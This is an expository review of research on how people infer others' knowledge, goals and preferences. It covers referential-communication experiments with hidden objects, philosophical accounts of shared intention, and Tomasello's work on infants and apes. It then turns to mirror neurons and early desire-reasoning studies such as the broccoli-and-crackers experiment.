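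An eye tracker recorded where the listeners looked. In a comparison condition, the hidden compartment held an object that didn't fit the description "small candle". Listeners looked at the hidden candle more than at this other object, and they took longer to settle on the right candle when the hidden one was there. In about a fifth of the test cases they reached for the hidden candle, though they sometimes corrected themselves.

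Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners often start by searching everything they themselves can see. This usually works, because two people in a room can see mostly the same things. Listeners then use common ground to correct the occasional mistake.

A listener might forget which compartments have backs, so Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) made the director's ignorance harder to overlook in *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults*. Before the director gave any instructions, each participant hid an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a paper bag, knowing that the director did not know what it was. A cassette tape lay where both could see it, and the director said to move the tape. About seven in ten participants tried at least once to move the bag, and nearly half did so in at least half of the critical cases. In a second experiment, participants believed that the director was mistaken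 about what was in the bag, but they still sometimes took him to mean the object that was really inside.

These adults could have passed Maxi's test easily. They knew what the director knew, and would presumably have said so if asked, but they didn't use this knowledge every time they interpreted a sentence.

The experiments show that people can know that someone differs from them and still fail to allow for it in time. A host may know that his guest feels the cold and still, when she mentions the window, open it wider because the room feels too warm to him. The experiments concerned knowledge rather than preferences. No participant moved the bag because they wanted the director to have sticky tape, so the findings don't show that people project their preferences in conversation.

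### Three replies

The first reply was that the grid was unfairly difficult, because the hidden candle was the smallest and so fitted "the small candle" better than the intended one did. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003), in *The Effects of Common Ground and Perspective on Domains of Referential Interpretation*, made the two candidates fit equally well. A listener might have two identical red triangles, one known to both partners and one known only to her. When the instruction mentioned the red one, listeners sometimes looked at the hidden triangle, but they were more likely to look at the shared one from the earliest moments when the words could have guided their eyes.

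In their second experiment, the speaker was sometimes misinformed about the objects in front of the listener. Listeners quickly identified the object by using what the speaker believed was there. So common ground can do more than correct a self-centred first interpretation. The results also confirm part of Keysar's claim, since listeners could not completely ignore the hidden triangle.

*Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, a review of the dispute, notes that researchers agree that people adapt to their partners but disagree about when and how. It discusses evidence for both early and delayed adaptation.

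Heller, Parisien and Stevenson (2016) proposed that the conflicting results come from a single process. In *Perspective-Taking Behavior as the Probabilistic Weighing of Multiple Domains*, they suggest that listeners consider the shared view and their own view at the same time, and give each some weight. If *w* is the weight on the shared view, the probability that the speaker means a particular object is:

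*w* × (its probability in the shared view) + (1 − *w*) × (its probability in the listener's own view)

Suppose, for illustration, that *w* is 0.7. In Keysar's grid, the medium-sized candle is the only good candidate in the shared view and the hidden candle is the only one in the listener's own view, so their probabilities are 70 and 30 per cent. With Hanna's two red triangles, the shared view again has only one good candidate, but the listener's own view is divided equally between the two. The shared triangle therefore gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85 per cent, and the hidden one gets 15 per cent. The same listener would look much more self-centred in Keysar's experiment than in Hanna's, although *w* was the same in both.

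Heller and colleagues supported the model with their own eye-tracking experiment. The model explains well where people look, but it doesn't explain why someone would then pick up the less probable candle. Perhaps the weight varies from person to person or moment to moment. The model also doesn't explain why the weight should be 0.7 rather than 1.

Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) argue in *The Division of Labor in Communication* that considering someone else's view takes effort, and that how much effort a listener should make depends on how much she can expect from the speaker. If speakers usually choose words that will be clear to her, she can take them at face value. In their model, which takes this effort into account, it is often best to consider the partner's view only to some degree.

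An initial experiment tested whether speakers do their share to prevent misunderstanding. Some speakers saw a grid with certain cells covered on their side, and knew their partner might see objects there. These speakers gave more detailed descriptions than speakers with no covered cells, allowing for the possibility that a hidden object resembled the one they meant.

The second experiment compared the scripted instructions in Keysar's kind of task with instructions that ordinary people gave in their own words. The scripts were less informative. A real speaker who knew there was something in the bag might have said "the cassette tape" where the script had only "the tape". Listeners made fewer mistakes with real speakers. Those who heard the script also made fewer as the game went on, apparently because they learned not to rely on the scripted director.

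This reply is the most persuasive because it explains both why people make the error and why it seldom causes trouble outside the laboratory. But it is still an error, since participants in the 2003 study had hidden the tape themselves and had everything they needed to interpret the instruction correctly. If listeners do little perspective-taking because they trust speakers to be clear, they will do badly whenever a speaker is less clear than she thinks.

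### Asking instead of inferring

People often ask for clarification when they notice that an expression could mean several things. In a 1983 study that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student handed passers-by a photograph of four types of flower and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out a little, 55 per cent described it at once, but when none did, only 15 per cent described one and the rest asked which flower he meant.

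The host can do the same. If he looks towards the window and says "Shut it?", his guest only has to nod. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 49 in 50 guests who want the window shut would say yes, and that only 1 in 50 who want it open wider would. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 49. The host who finds the room stuffy started from odds of 1 to 3 that she wants it shut, and he moves to 49 to 3, or about 94 per cent. The host who started from 3 to 1 moves to 147 to 1, which is over 99 per cent. After one short question, both hosts are confident that she wants the window shut, so it hardly matters which of them had projected his own comfort onto her.

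So asking, checking and repairing replace some of what a host would otherwise have to infer from shared background or his own point of view. The visitor who shares no language with him benefits most. They have little common ground, but he can start to close the window and watch her face to see whether she objects.

The host still has to think of the possible meanings himself. If his guest wanted the curtain drawn, asking "Shut it?" won't reveal that, though if she shakes her head he will at least know to try something else. People don't ask about everything, either. If the host also checked whether he should close the window today, gently and without breaking the glass, answering him would take his guest more effort than closing it herself. People use conversation to settle the points that someone thinks are doubtful and worth asking about, and they leave the other details to what they take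 for granted about each other, including the values they assume they share.

Some misunderstandings therefore go unrepaired, most obviously when the listener has no doubt. The participant who reached for the hidden candle did not ask "which one?", because from where he sat there was only one smallest candle. A self-centred interpretation can remove the ambiguity that would have prompted a question. The speaker may not notice the problem either. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences so as to convey one particular meaning. The speakers tended to overestimate how often listeners had understood them.

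A misunderstanding can also persist because the next remark fits both interpretations. If Ann asks whether Bob has seen the film at the Roxy, and he says that he has and that it was very funny, his answer fits both *Monkey Business* and *A Day at the Races*. They may talk for some time without realising that they mean different films. In the window case, a host may shut the window because he thinks the street noise is bothering his guest, when she is actually cold. She thanks him, and neither notices the misunderstanding until he brings her a drink with ice.

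Repair can also come too late. If he slams the window, his guest can tell him that this wasn't what she meant, but by then the noise has woken the child. The Lego builders avoided this problem by holding the block in the air first. People can do this only when an action has a stage at which others can see it and it can still be reversed.

Finally, people sometimes pretend that they have understood or been understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who goes on with a conversation signals that she thinks she has understood, but she may be mistaken or hiding her confusion. The speaker can also hide a misunderstanding. For example, a guest who wanted more air may watch her host shut the window, decide that correcting him would be rude, and thank him. He will then remember her as someone who feels the cold, and may shut the window before her next visit.

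## Shared intentionality, from 1989 to the present

Clark and Schaefer compared asking a question to shaking hands because each takes two people. But two people can also act side by side without doing anything together. Strangers walking up the same pavement keep pace and avoid bumping into each other, yet neither would say they were out for a walk together. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have tried to work out what else walking together requires. The psychologist Michael Tomasello used one of their answers to explain how human minds came to differ from those of other apes.

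### Two people on a walk

Margaret Gilbert introduced her account in *On Social Facts* (1989) and made the walk its standard example in *Walking Together* (1990). If Sue and Jack are out for a walk and Jack turns down a side street without a word, Sue can call him back or complain. She couldn't complain to a stranger who did the same. Gilbert concludes that people who walk together have obligations to each other, which come from a joint commitment. Sue and Jack make this commitment when each openly shows that they are ready to walk with the other, and neither can cancel it alone. They are still walking together even if Jack is bored and Sue is hoping for an excuse to go home.

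John Searle (1990), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, looked for the difference in what each person intends. He argued that Sue's intention has the form "we are walking", which can't be reduced to intentions about her own movements plus beliefs about Jack. He imagines business-school graduates who all believe that they will help humanity most by pursuing their own interests. In one version, each sets out to do so, knowing that the others will too. In another, they make a pact on graduation day to do so. The graduates might behave the same way in both versions, but only those who made the pact have what Searle calls a we-intention.

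Searle places the we-intention entirely in the individual's head, so Jack could have one even if Sue were only walking in the same direction. Searle accepts that Jack would then be mistaken, but his account leaves unclear what must be true of Sue as well as Jack for them to be walking together.

Michael Bratman tried to manage with ordinary intentions. In *Shared Intention* (1993), he proposed conditions under which, roughly, Sue and Jack intend to walk to the station together:

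1. Each intends that they walk there.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both of these intentions, and by way of detailed plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Their plans can differ as long as they can carry out both. Jack may want to go by the river while Sue cares only about buying bread on the way. The strangers on the pavement don't meet even the first condition. Bratman also wanted to exclude a gangster who intends that the two of you go to New York, and intends to get you there in the boot of his car, because the gangster's plan doesn't rely on your intentions.

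In an earlier paper, *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman set further conditions for calling an activity cooperative. The partners must respond to each other as they act, and each must be willing to help if the other gets into difficulty. Two singers who perform a duet but would not help each other if one faltered are singing together without cooperating in his sense.

Bratman's conditions don't mention obligations. He thinks that people who share an intention usually do have obligations to each other, because they have made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them, but that they could share it without any. Gilbert thinks obligations are the main part of sharing an intention. As a result, two people walking together must know each other's intentions on Bratman's account, while on Gilbert's they must know what they have committed themselves to and may know very little about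 what the other would like to be doing.

### What human infants add

Tomasello and colleagues adapted Bratman's account for their 2005 theory of shared intentionality. They define a goal as shared when each partner has the goal of doing the thing together and both know this. Two people who each want a box open, and know this about each other, don't necessarily share a goal, because they may race to open it. It also isn't enough for one person to want the other to take part. Someone who suggests going to the cinema wants her friend to come willingly, not because the friend's mother forced her to.

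They argue that other apes already understand a good deal about goals. In one experiment, a person passed food to chimpanzees through a hole in a plastic wall. He sometimes refused to hand over a piece, and sometimes tried to but couldn't. The chimpanzees gestured more and left earlier when he was unwilling than when he was unable. Human infants showed a similar difference with toys from 9 months, but not at 6 months. In another experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one mostly went for food the dominant one couldn't see.

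Chimpanzees can apparently tell what someone is trying to do, at least in simple cases. According to Tomasello and colleagues, humans also want to share emotions, experiences and activities for their own sake, and can represent a joint activity as a whole, as if from above, with one goal and two roles. If my role is to hold the box steady while you cut it open, I have to understand your role too, so that I can help you with it or swap roles with you.

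In their account, the infant's understanding of other people and her motive to share develop together:

| Age | What the infant understands about others | What she shares with them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months | They move and act by themselves | Emotions and turn-taking | Exchanging smiles and sounds with a parent |
| About 9 months | They pursue goals and persist until they succeed | Goals, and the sight of the same things | Rolling a ball back and forth |
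| About 14 months | They choose plans, and choose what to attend to | Joint intentions and joint attention | Holding out a basket for an adult who earlier held it for her |

Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing and both know they are doing so together. Infants seem to want it for its own sake. When 12-month-olds pointed at something, they were dissatisfied if an adult only looked at it, or only looked at them and smiled. They were satisfied when the adult looked back and forth between them and the object and said something positive about it.

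Tomasello and colleagues think infants come to understand certain states of mind in others only after experiencing those states themselves, and then use that experience to simulate what the other person is experiencing. But in a joint activity, infants must also allow for a partner wanting to do something different from what they are doing. An infant who assumed her partner wanted to do exactly what she was doing would never learn to hold the basket while he put the toys in.

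### Toddlers and chimpanzees with a partner

The best-known experiments on these claims came out soon afterwards. Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, let 24 infants aged 18 months watch an adult struggle with ten tasks. In one task, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it. In the comparison condition, he threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two of the infants helped at least once, and in six of the ten tasks infants helped significantly more often when he needed help. Three young chimpanzees also fetched objects a person was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem.

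A child who fetches the peg has worked out what the man wants and is willing to help him get it. She doesn't have to share a goal with him, since she may have no interest in hanging up washing together. In 2007, Warneken and other colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda handed a person a stick he was reaching for, whether or not he offered a reward. The 2005 theory's further claim that apes do not help others in their efforts was therefore too strong.

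*Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) reports a more direct test of joint activity. The researchers gave children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees four tasks to do with an adult. Two were problems that required two partners to solve, and the others were games, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that both partners held. Partway through, the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to get him to start again, but none of the chimpanzees did. The chimpanzees also took no interest in the games.

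Children might encourage an adult to continue a game because they see her as a partner in a shared goal, or only because they want the block to bounce and can't manage the trampoline alone. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012) conceded in *Collaborative Partner or Social Tool?* that this earlier criterion for a shared goal was fairly weak. They tested children of 21 and 27 months in games where the child sometimes needed the partner and sometimes could have reached the goal without her. The children encouraged her to continue equally often in both cases, and did so more when she was unable to go on than when she was unwilling. These results suggest that they saw her as more than a tool for reaching the goal.

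Wanting a partner back is different from thinking that she owes you something. Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) tested whether children understand this difference in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*. An adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or simply joined in, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds reacted more often when there had been an agreement, for instance by waiting for her or trying to bring her back. The 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference. In a second study, an attraction elsewhere drew three- and four-year-olds away from an adult. They were more likely to acknowledge leaving, for example by looking at her or handing her the toy, if they had agreed to play together.

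Three-year-olds therefore behave much as Gilbert says people walking together should. The evidence suggests that 18-month-olds have a weaker motive, a wish to carry on with that particular person, which fits Bratman's account more easily than Gilbert's.

### One gesture, two requests

Pointing can convey even less on its own than the guest's question about the window. In their 2005 reply to critics, Tomasello and colleagues give an example in which I meet you in the street and point to a building. You can see which building I mean, but not why you should look at it. If we both know that you are looking for your dentist's office, and we both know that we share this knowledge, you understand at once.

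They describe a task in which chimpanzees seem to have the same difficulty as the puzzled passer-by. Someone hides food in one of several buckets, and another person points to the right one. The chimpanzees follow the gesture to the bucket but then choose at random, although they choose correctly if the person tips the bucket to show them the food. Infants find the hidden toy in a similar game soon after their first birthday. Tomasello and colleagues prefer the explanation that the infant understands that the adult's role in the game is to help her find the toy, so she knows why he is pointing.

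In *Infants Use Shared Experience to Interpret Pointing Gestures*, Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) designed studies in which the meaning of a pointing gesture depended on what the infant had done with the person pointing. In the simpler study, a 14-month-old and an adult tidied toys into a basket together. If that adult then pointed to a toy still lying out, infants tended to put it in the basket. They were less likely to do so if an adult who hadn't tidied up with them pointed to it in the same way. In a harder version, two adults each did a different activity with the infant before one of them pointed. Infants of 18 months responded according to what they had done with the adult who was pointing, but 14-month-olds did not.

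Of these experiments, this one is the most informative about how people read goals. In the helping tasks, anyone who walked in could see that the man wanted the peg he was straining to reach. Here neither the toy nor the gesture revealed the goal. The infants presumably liked the toy equally whoever pointed, so they couldn't have used their own preference to tell the two requests apart. General knowledge about what people want when they point wouldn't have helped either. The infants had to use what Clark calls personal common ground. In Bayesian terms, the gesture fits several wishes about equally well, and the infant's shared experience with this adult supplies the prior.

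However, the infants may simply have associated one adult with tidying up and the other with something else, without thinking about what the adult took to be shared. That association would be enough to get the right answer here, but it would fail if the adult had forgotten the earlier activity or had never known that the infant was involved. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

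In *How 14- and 18-Month-Olds Know What Others Have Experienced*, Henrike Moll and Tomasello (2007) tested whether infants could tell which toy was new to an adult. The adult encountered two toys and left the room, and the infant then played with a third. When the adult came back and asked excitedly for one of the three, the infant had to work out that he meant the one he had not seen. The 14-month-olds could do this if they had played with the first two toys together with him, but not if they had only watched him examine them. The 18-month-olds could do it in both cases. Neither group could do it if the adult had only watched from a distance while the infant played with the first two toys.

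The younger infants had seen the adult handle the toys, so a lack of information doesn't explain their failure. Doing something with another person seems to make that person's experience easier to track. This supports the theory's claim that sharing comes early and helps infants understand people, but it doesn't show that infants represent even the first few of the endless levels of common knowledge.

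### Apes reconsidered

The journal that published the 2005 theory printed 31 commentaries with it, and several of the sharpest were about apes. Christophe Boesch, who had studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, objected that the theory ignored how they hunt monkeys. In 77 per cent of 274 group hunts, the chimpanzees had taken four different roles. A driver pushed the monkeys in one direction, blockers stopped them from scattering, a chaser ran after them, and an ambusher cut off their escape. Drivers made 1 per cent of the captures and received about a third as much meat as the chimpanzees that caught the monkeys. Boesch argued that a selfish chimpanzee would wait on the ground for a monkey to fall instead of driving the monkeys.

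Tomasello and colleagues answered that each hunter might just be maximizing its own chance of catching the prey, given where the others already are. A chimpanzee that arrives after others have taken the best positions may do best by giving chase. They also noted that older and higher-ranking chimpanzees tend to fill certain roles and might get more meat anyway. The hunts therefore don't prove that the hunters share a goal, though they may still have one.

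Experiments since then have narrowed the gap. In 2005, nobody had published a study in which chimpanzees collaborated by playing different and complementary roles. Alicia Melis and Tomasello (2013) reported one in *Chimpanzees' Strategic Helping in a Collaborative Task*. Two chimpanzees each needed a different tool to get food together, and the experimenters gave both tools to one of them. Most of the chimpanzees passed their partner a tool, usually the one the partner needed.

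The finding that chimpanzees never try to bring back a partner hasn't held up in general either. In *Spontaneous Triadic Engagement in Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2013), Evan MacLean and Brian Hare ran five experiments with 119 apes in total. The apes passed a ball back and forth with a person, and when he interrupted the game they tried to get him to continue. The three chimpanzees tested in 2006 were evidently too few to settle what apes can do. But the apes in the 2013 experiments still differed from human children, in that they preferred to play with the object alone when their companion was another ape.

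In *Assessing Joint Commitment as a Process in Great Apes* (2021), Raphaela Heesen and colleagues looked for signs of commitment between apes. They analysed 1,242 bouts of play and grooming among bonobos and chimpanzees in zoos. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before about 90 per cent of these bouts and chimpanzees before 69 per cent. Both species also did so before ending most bouts, much as people say hello and goodbye. These exchanges resemble the openness that Gilbert requires, but an ape might instead signal to avoid startling or annoying a companion. The evidence of obligation would be stronger if apes objected when a partner left without signalling but not when it signalled first.

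Apes also take some account of what others don't know. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) placed a model snake near wild chimpanzees, which were more likely to give alarm calls if their companions hadn't seen it. In *Bonobos Point More for Ignorant than Knowledgeable Social Partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye tested three male bonobos. A person had to find a treat under one of three cups and give it to the bonobo. When the person hadn't seen where the treat was, the bonobos pointed about a second and a half sooner, and in roughly 20 per cent more trials, than when he had.

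One of the three was Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up among people and learned to communicate with symbols. In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues cited research suggesting that he did not adjust his messages to what a listener knew. The new result is evidence against that, although three bonobos used to living with people aren't a representative sample of the species. They were also pointing to get food for themselves. The 2005 theory gave more weight to pointing done only to inform someone or share an interest, which this experiment didn't test.

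Upbringing complicates the comparison. Allen Gardner complained in his commentary that psychologists were comparing children from comfortable homes with chimpanzees from cages. Tomasello and colleagues replied that they had found similar negative results with young chimpanzees raised mostly by humans. But apes that grow up with people and symbols seem to understand pointing better than other captive apes, so at least part of the difference depends on experience.

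The evidence fits a difference between humans and apes in how often and with whom they want to do things together, and perhaps in whether they would do so with no other reward. It no longer supports a simple division between humans who share goals and apes who can't. The 2005 theory's claim about motivation has held up better than its claim that apes lack the necessary skills.

### How much an infant has to know

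Other critics thought the theory's conditions were too demanding for infants. Bratman requires Sue to have intentions about Jack's intentions, and to know that he knows about hers. Deborah Tollefsen (2005) argued in *Let's Pretend!* that young children, who still fail false-belief tasks, are unlikely to have such complicated thoughts, yet they plainly do things with other people. She proposed weaker conditions based on joint attention and an awareness that others act with goals.

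Stephen Butterfill (2012) raised a further problem in *Joint Action and Development*. Tomasello wanted joint activity to help explain how children come to understand minds, but the explanation would be circular if taking part already required a sophisticated understanding of minds. Butterfill suggested that two people can share a goal if each expects the other to act towards it and expects their combined efforts to achieve it. A child building a tower with her father could meet these conditions without thinking about what he thinks she intends.

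Tomasello and colleagues were surprised that more commentators hadn't attacked their claim that infants share goals and intentions at 14 months, which they said had "the least empirical support of any in the article". Malinda Carpenter, one of the co-authors, defended a version of the claim in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?* (2009). She argued that one-year-olds already understand something of other people's goals and of what they and others have experienced together.

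Celia Brownell and her colleagues objected that this evidence came only from infants with adults. Two 12-month-olds who know each other exchange looks or sounds less than once an hour when they are in a room together, and cooperative play between children of the same age begins only between 20 and 24 months. An adult can make an infant look like a better partner than she is by waiting for her, interpreting her movements generously and doing most of the coordinating. Tomasello and colleagues replied that an infant who can collaborate with anyone at all has the ability. Their reply is reasonable for the later studies, which carefully controlled the experimenter's behavior, but less so for everyday play with a parent.

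Butterfill's simpler conditions seem to best match what infants do in their second year. They fit the children who wanted their partner back and those who tidied away the toy. Bratman's full conditions may describe adults planning a walk, and Gilbert's obligations appear in the experiments at about age three.

### From joint to collective

In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), Tomasello divided the evolution of shared intentionality into two stages. He proposed that early humans, perhaps 400,000 years ago, came to depend on collaborating with a partner to find food. They developed joint intentionality, in which two individuals form a goal together and keep track of each other's roles and points of view. From about 150,000 years ago, once groups grew larger and began to compete, modern humans added collective intentionality, which let people expect strangers in their own group to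 know the same conventions and follow the same norms. In 2025, Tomasello asked how to make artificial agents more like natural ones.

In *Becoming Human* (2019), Tomasello found a similar sequence in children, with joint intentionality from about nine months and collective intentionality from about three years. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello illustrate the later stage in *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), where they taught two- and three-year-olds a new game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. The three-year-olds protested and told the puppet how one is supposed to do it, while the two-year-olds objected less clearly. The rule was arbitrary and the children had no stake in how the puppet played, so they seem to have thought the rule applied to anyone who joined the game.

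Infants show these abilities years before they can find food, which is odd if collaborative hunting and gathering produced them. Researchers such as Sarah Hrdy and Judith Burkart explain this through cooperative breeding, in which adults other than the parents help raise the young. Humans share this habit with marmosets and tamarins but with no other ape. A human infant had to win the attention of several adults, often in competition with her siblings. On this view, infants who were better at sharing smiles and interests received better care and survived more often.

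*Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality* (Planer, 2023) examines a 2017 model by Tomasello and Iván González-Cabrera that combines both explanations, in which cooperative breeding produced the basic skills and motives in infants and foraging later extended them in adults. This fits Brownell's observation, since infants trying to attract care should direct their efforts at adults rather than at each other.

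Planer sees two problems with the model, which says that shared intentionality appeared when a new motive to share emotions met an understanding of goals that other apes already had. First, to share attention with an adult, an infant has to think about what the adult thinks about the infant's own thoughts. Planer doesn't think this ability has to extend to further and further levels, as common knowledge does, but there is little evidence that other apes have it, so the model assumes an ability that it should explain. Second, he argues, infants would have gained nothing from sharing a smile unless adults already enjoyed such exchanges and cared for those infants better as a result.

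Planer proposes the opposite order, in which adults first developed the skills and motives for foraging together, and cooperative breeding then made these appear earlier and earlier in childhood. This avoids both problems, because adults would already have been able to recognise an infant's efforts and would already have wanted to share experiences. But fossils can't show when infants started pointing things out to people, so the choice between the two orders depends largely on which assumptions about other apes seem safer. Neither order affects how children's understanding works now.

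In another commentary, György Gergely and Gergely Csibra raised a more basic doubt, about whether cooperation requires a motive to share experiences. They imagined two selfish apes who fully understand each other's intentions and can tell each other relevant things. Such apes could agree on a plan and divide the work whenever both stood to gain, without any such motive. Tomasello and colleagues replied that telling someone something relevant already depends on a shared background, as in the dentist example. That seems right about communication, but it doesn't show that partners must enjoy sharing, since people who dislike each other can still do business.

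The 2005 theory attributed the social difficulties of autistic children to a lack of this motive. Eline Verbeke and her colleagues replied that, in their clinical experience, some autistic adults are intensely interested in what others think and feel, and spend a great deal of time trying to work it out, but still find it hard in everyday situations. If so, a person may also want very much to understand others without being able to do it easily.

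### Shared goals and shared values

People can share a goal for the moment without having the same values. Bratman explicitly allows people to share an intention for different reasons. Jack may be walking for his health and Sue for company, and each may think the other's reason silly. The adult holding one side of the trampoline presumably cared much less about the bouncing block than the child did, but they could still bounce it together.

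People can also value the same thing without sharing a goal. Tomasello and colleagues point out that two animals competing for a piece of food have the "same" goal in one sense, since each wants the food. The animals fight because their preferences match.

The experiments with infants are evidence only that infants can share goals for the moment. Liebal's 14-month-olds used a few minutes of tidying up to work out what an adult wanted, and the procedure did not require them to care about tidiness or to think that he did. The partners did need to share one attitude, a willingness to take part. Infants who point things out just to share their interest seem to value the sharing itself, but they learn little from it about what else the other person values.

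Collective intentionality is closer to shared values, because people who grow up with the same norms usually come to care about many of the same things. Still, the children who corrected the puppet had learned the rule only minutes before. They applied it to others and insisted on it, which shows that they represented a norm and treated it as binding, but not that they held a value in Schwartz's sense, one that motivates people across many situations.

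Sharing a goal with someone also doesn't reveal everything about how they want to achieve it. Suppose the guest and her host are clearing the table after dinner, and she points to a stack of plates. He knows immediately that she wants him to take them to the kitchen, whatever he thinks of her taste in music or politics. But he can't tell from the shared task whether she would prefer that he make two quiet trips past the child's door or one noisy one. For that he needs to know something about her, or assume that she cares about the same things he does.

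## How far people start from themselves: experiments from 1992 to 2018

The host who carries the plates past the child's door has to know something about his guest or assume that she cares about the same things he does. Between 1992 and 2018, psychologists and neuroscientists tried to measure how much people assume that others are like them, and how quickly they drop that assumption when the other person turns out to be different. The evidence that attracted most attention at first came from monkeys, and it concerned hand movements rather than preferences.

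### Mirror neurons

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists in Parma, Italy, were recording from single cells in an area of the macaque brain that helps to plan movements. The cells fired when a monkey grasped, held or tore something. Some also fired between trials, when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set up the next one. Di Pellegrino and colleagues (1992), in *Understanding motor events*, reported that many of these cells responded when the monkey watched a person pick up food or handle an object. Often, a cell that fired when the monkey made a particular movement responded only if the person made the same movement. Researchers later called such cells mirror neurons.

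The cells seemed to respond to the purpose of a movement. Some cells in the area fire when the monkey grasps an object with either hand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the early recordings, mirror neurons did not fire when an experimenter mimed a grasp without an object.

In 1998 the simulation theorist Alvin Goldman and Vittorio Gallese, one of the Parma group, argued that mirror neurons supported simulation theory. They compared the cells' activity to a simulation run in reverse, from an action back to what led to it. They proposed that when mirror neurons fire in an observer, her brain is producing the plan she would use to make the movement herself, but she marks the plan as somebody else's and doesn't carry it out. Simulation theory predicts this kind of match between two people's states, they argued, while theory theory gives no reason to expect it.

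They also had evidence from people. In 1995, Luciano Fadiga and colleagues had applied magnetic pulses to volunteers' motor cortex while the volunteers watched someone grasp objects. The pulses produced stronger responses than usual, but only in the muscles the volunteers would have used to make the same grasp.

Gallese and Goldman claimed less than many people who later cited them. They described mirror neurons as a primitive version of simulation, or perhaps its evolutionary forerunner. They also accepted that the match between observer and actor extends only to a plan for moving, whereas a mindreader usually wants to know the goal behind the movement.

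This gap became the main objection. A person reaching for a window latch may want to shut the window or open it wider. An observer whose motor system copies the reach forms the same plan in both cases, so she can't tell from the copy which one the person wants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the one-to-many problem.

Some mirror neurons do distinguish between further goals. Certain cells fire more strongly when the monkey sees someone grasp food to eat it than when the person grasps it to put it somewhere else. More recent studies suggest that people move slightly differently depending on what they intend to do next, so an observer could narrow down the goal a little by watching the exact path of the hand. But a cell that fires more for one sequence may only reflect what the brain has already concluded from the surroundings. And even if the host could tell from his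 guest's hand that she was about to shut the window, he wouldn't know whether the cold or the noise was bothering her.

Part of the disagreement was about what "action understanding" meant. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, pointed out that researchers had used the term for perceiving an action, identifying its goal, and working out the person's intentions in a particular context. Evidence that mirror neurons contribute to perceiving an action could therefore be mistaken for evidence that they contribute to all three.

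In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, published eight years later, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed the evidence from brain imaging, patients with brain damage, and brain stimulation. They concluded that the areas containing mirror neurons help people tell one type of grip from another but not infer what somebody intends. In a passage quoted in the slides *Motor Mindreading?*, they say that these areas represent the action of opening a particular bottle rather than the more abstract goal "to open".

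Cecilia Heyes also argues that mirror neurons form through experience. When a parent imitates a baby, or people dance in step, they see and perform the same action at the same time, and cells that control the action come to respond to the sight of it. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* quotes her view that such cells are as easy to undo as they are to make. On this account, they are a by-product of ordinary learning and did not evolve for mindreading. Other researchers think genes may still guide the learning.

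Gregory Hickok had earlier attacked a related theory of speech perception, and he extended his criticism in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014). He and Gallese had a friendly debate in New York the following year. Mirror neurons have since largely dropped out of scientific discussion, according to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024).

Mirroring may be more useful for recognising dislikes than plans. In a 2003 study described by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched films of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula was active in both cases. If someone makes a disgusted face at a food, an observer can conclude she doesn't want more of it. But the observer still has to put his own liking for the food aside, which very young children seem to find difficult.

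### Broccoli and crackers

Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested infants of 14 and 18 months with a bowl of raw broccoli and a bowl of crackers. The infants tasted both, and nearly all preferred the crackers. Then an experimenter tasted both in front of them. With some infants she looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with others she did the reverse. She then held out her hand between the bowls and asked for some.

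When the experimenter had liked the broccoli, about seven in ten of the 18-month-olds who responded gave her broccoli. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, whichever food she had liked.

The older infants can't have relied on their own taste or on a general belief that people like crackers, because either would have led them to hand over crackers. They had to use what they had just seen of this particular woman. The experiment therefore seems to show the age at which children first let evidence about one person override their own preference. This fits the finding that children can allow for a desire they don't share long before they can predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

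The younger infants' behaviour is harder to interpret. Because they wanted crackers themselves, they may have thought that the experimenter did too. Or they may have had no view about what she wanted and picked up the food they liked, just as Sarah the chimpanzee may have picked the photographs she liked.

Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task in 2018 and questioned whether it shows that toddlers understand desires as subjective. A toddler could hand over the broccoli without thinking about anybody's desires. She has just seen the woman smile after tasting it and may want to see the smile again. Or the woman's enthusiasm may have made the broccoli seem more interesting. To help separate these possibilities, a second adult who has tasted nothing could ask for food. A child who thinks the first woman has an unusual taste should offer the second adult crackers, while a child who now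 thinks of broccoli as the good food should offer broccoli.

### Starting from oneself and adjusting

Adults know that tastes and opinions differ. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar and colleagues argued that adults nevertheless start as the 14-month-olds do, by assuming that others share their view. On this account, they then move away from that assumption in steps and stop as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible.

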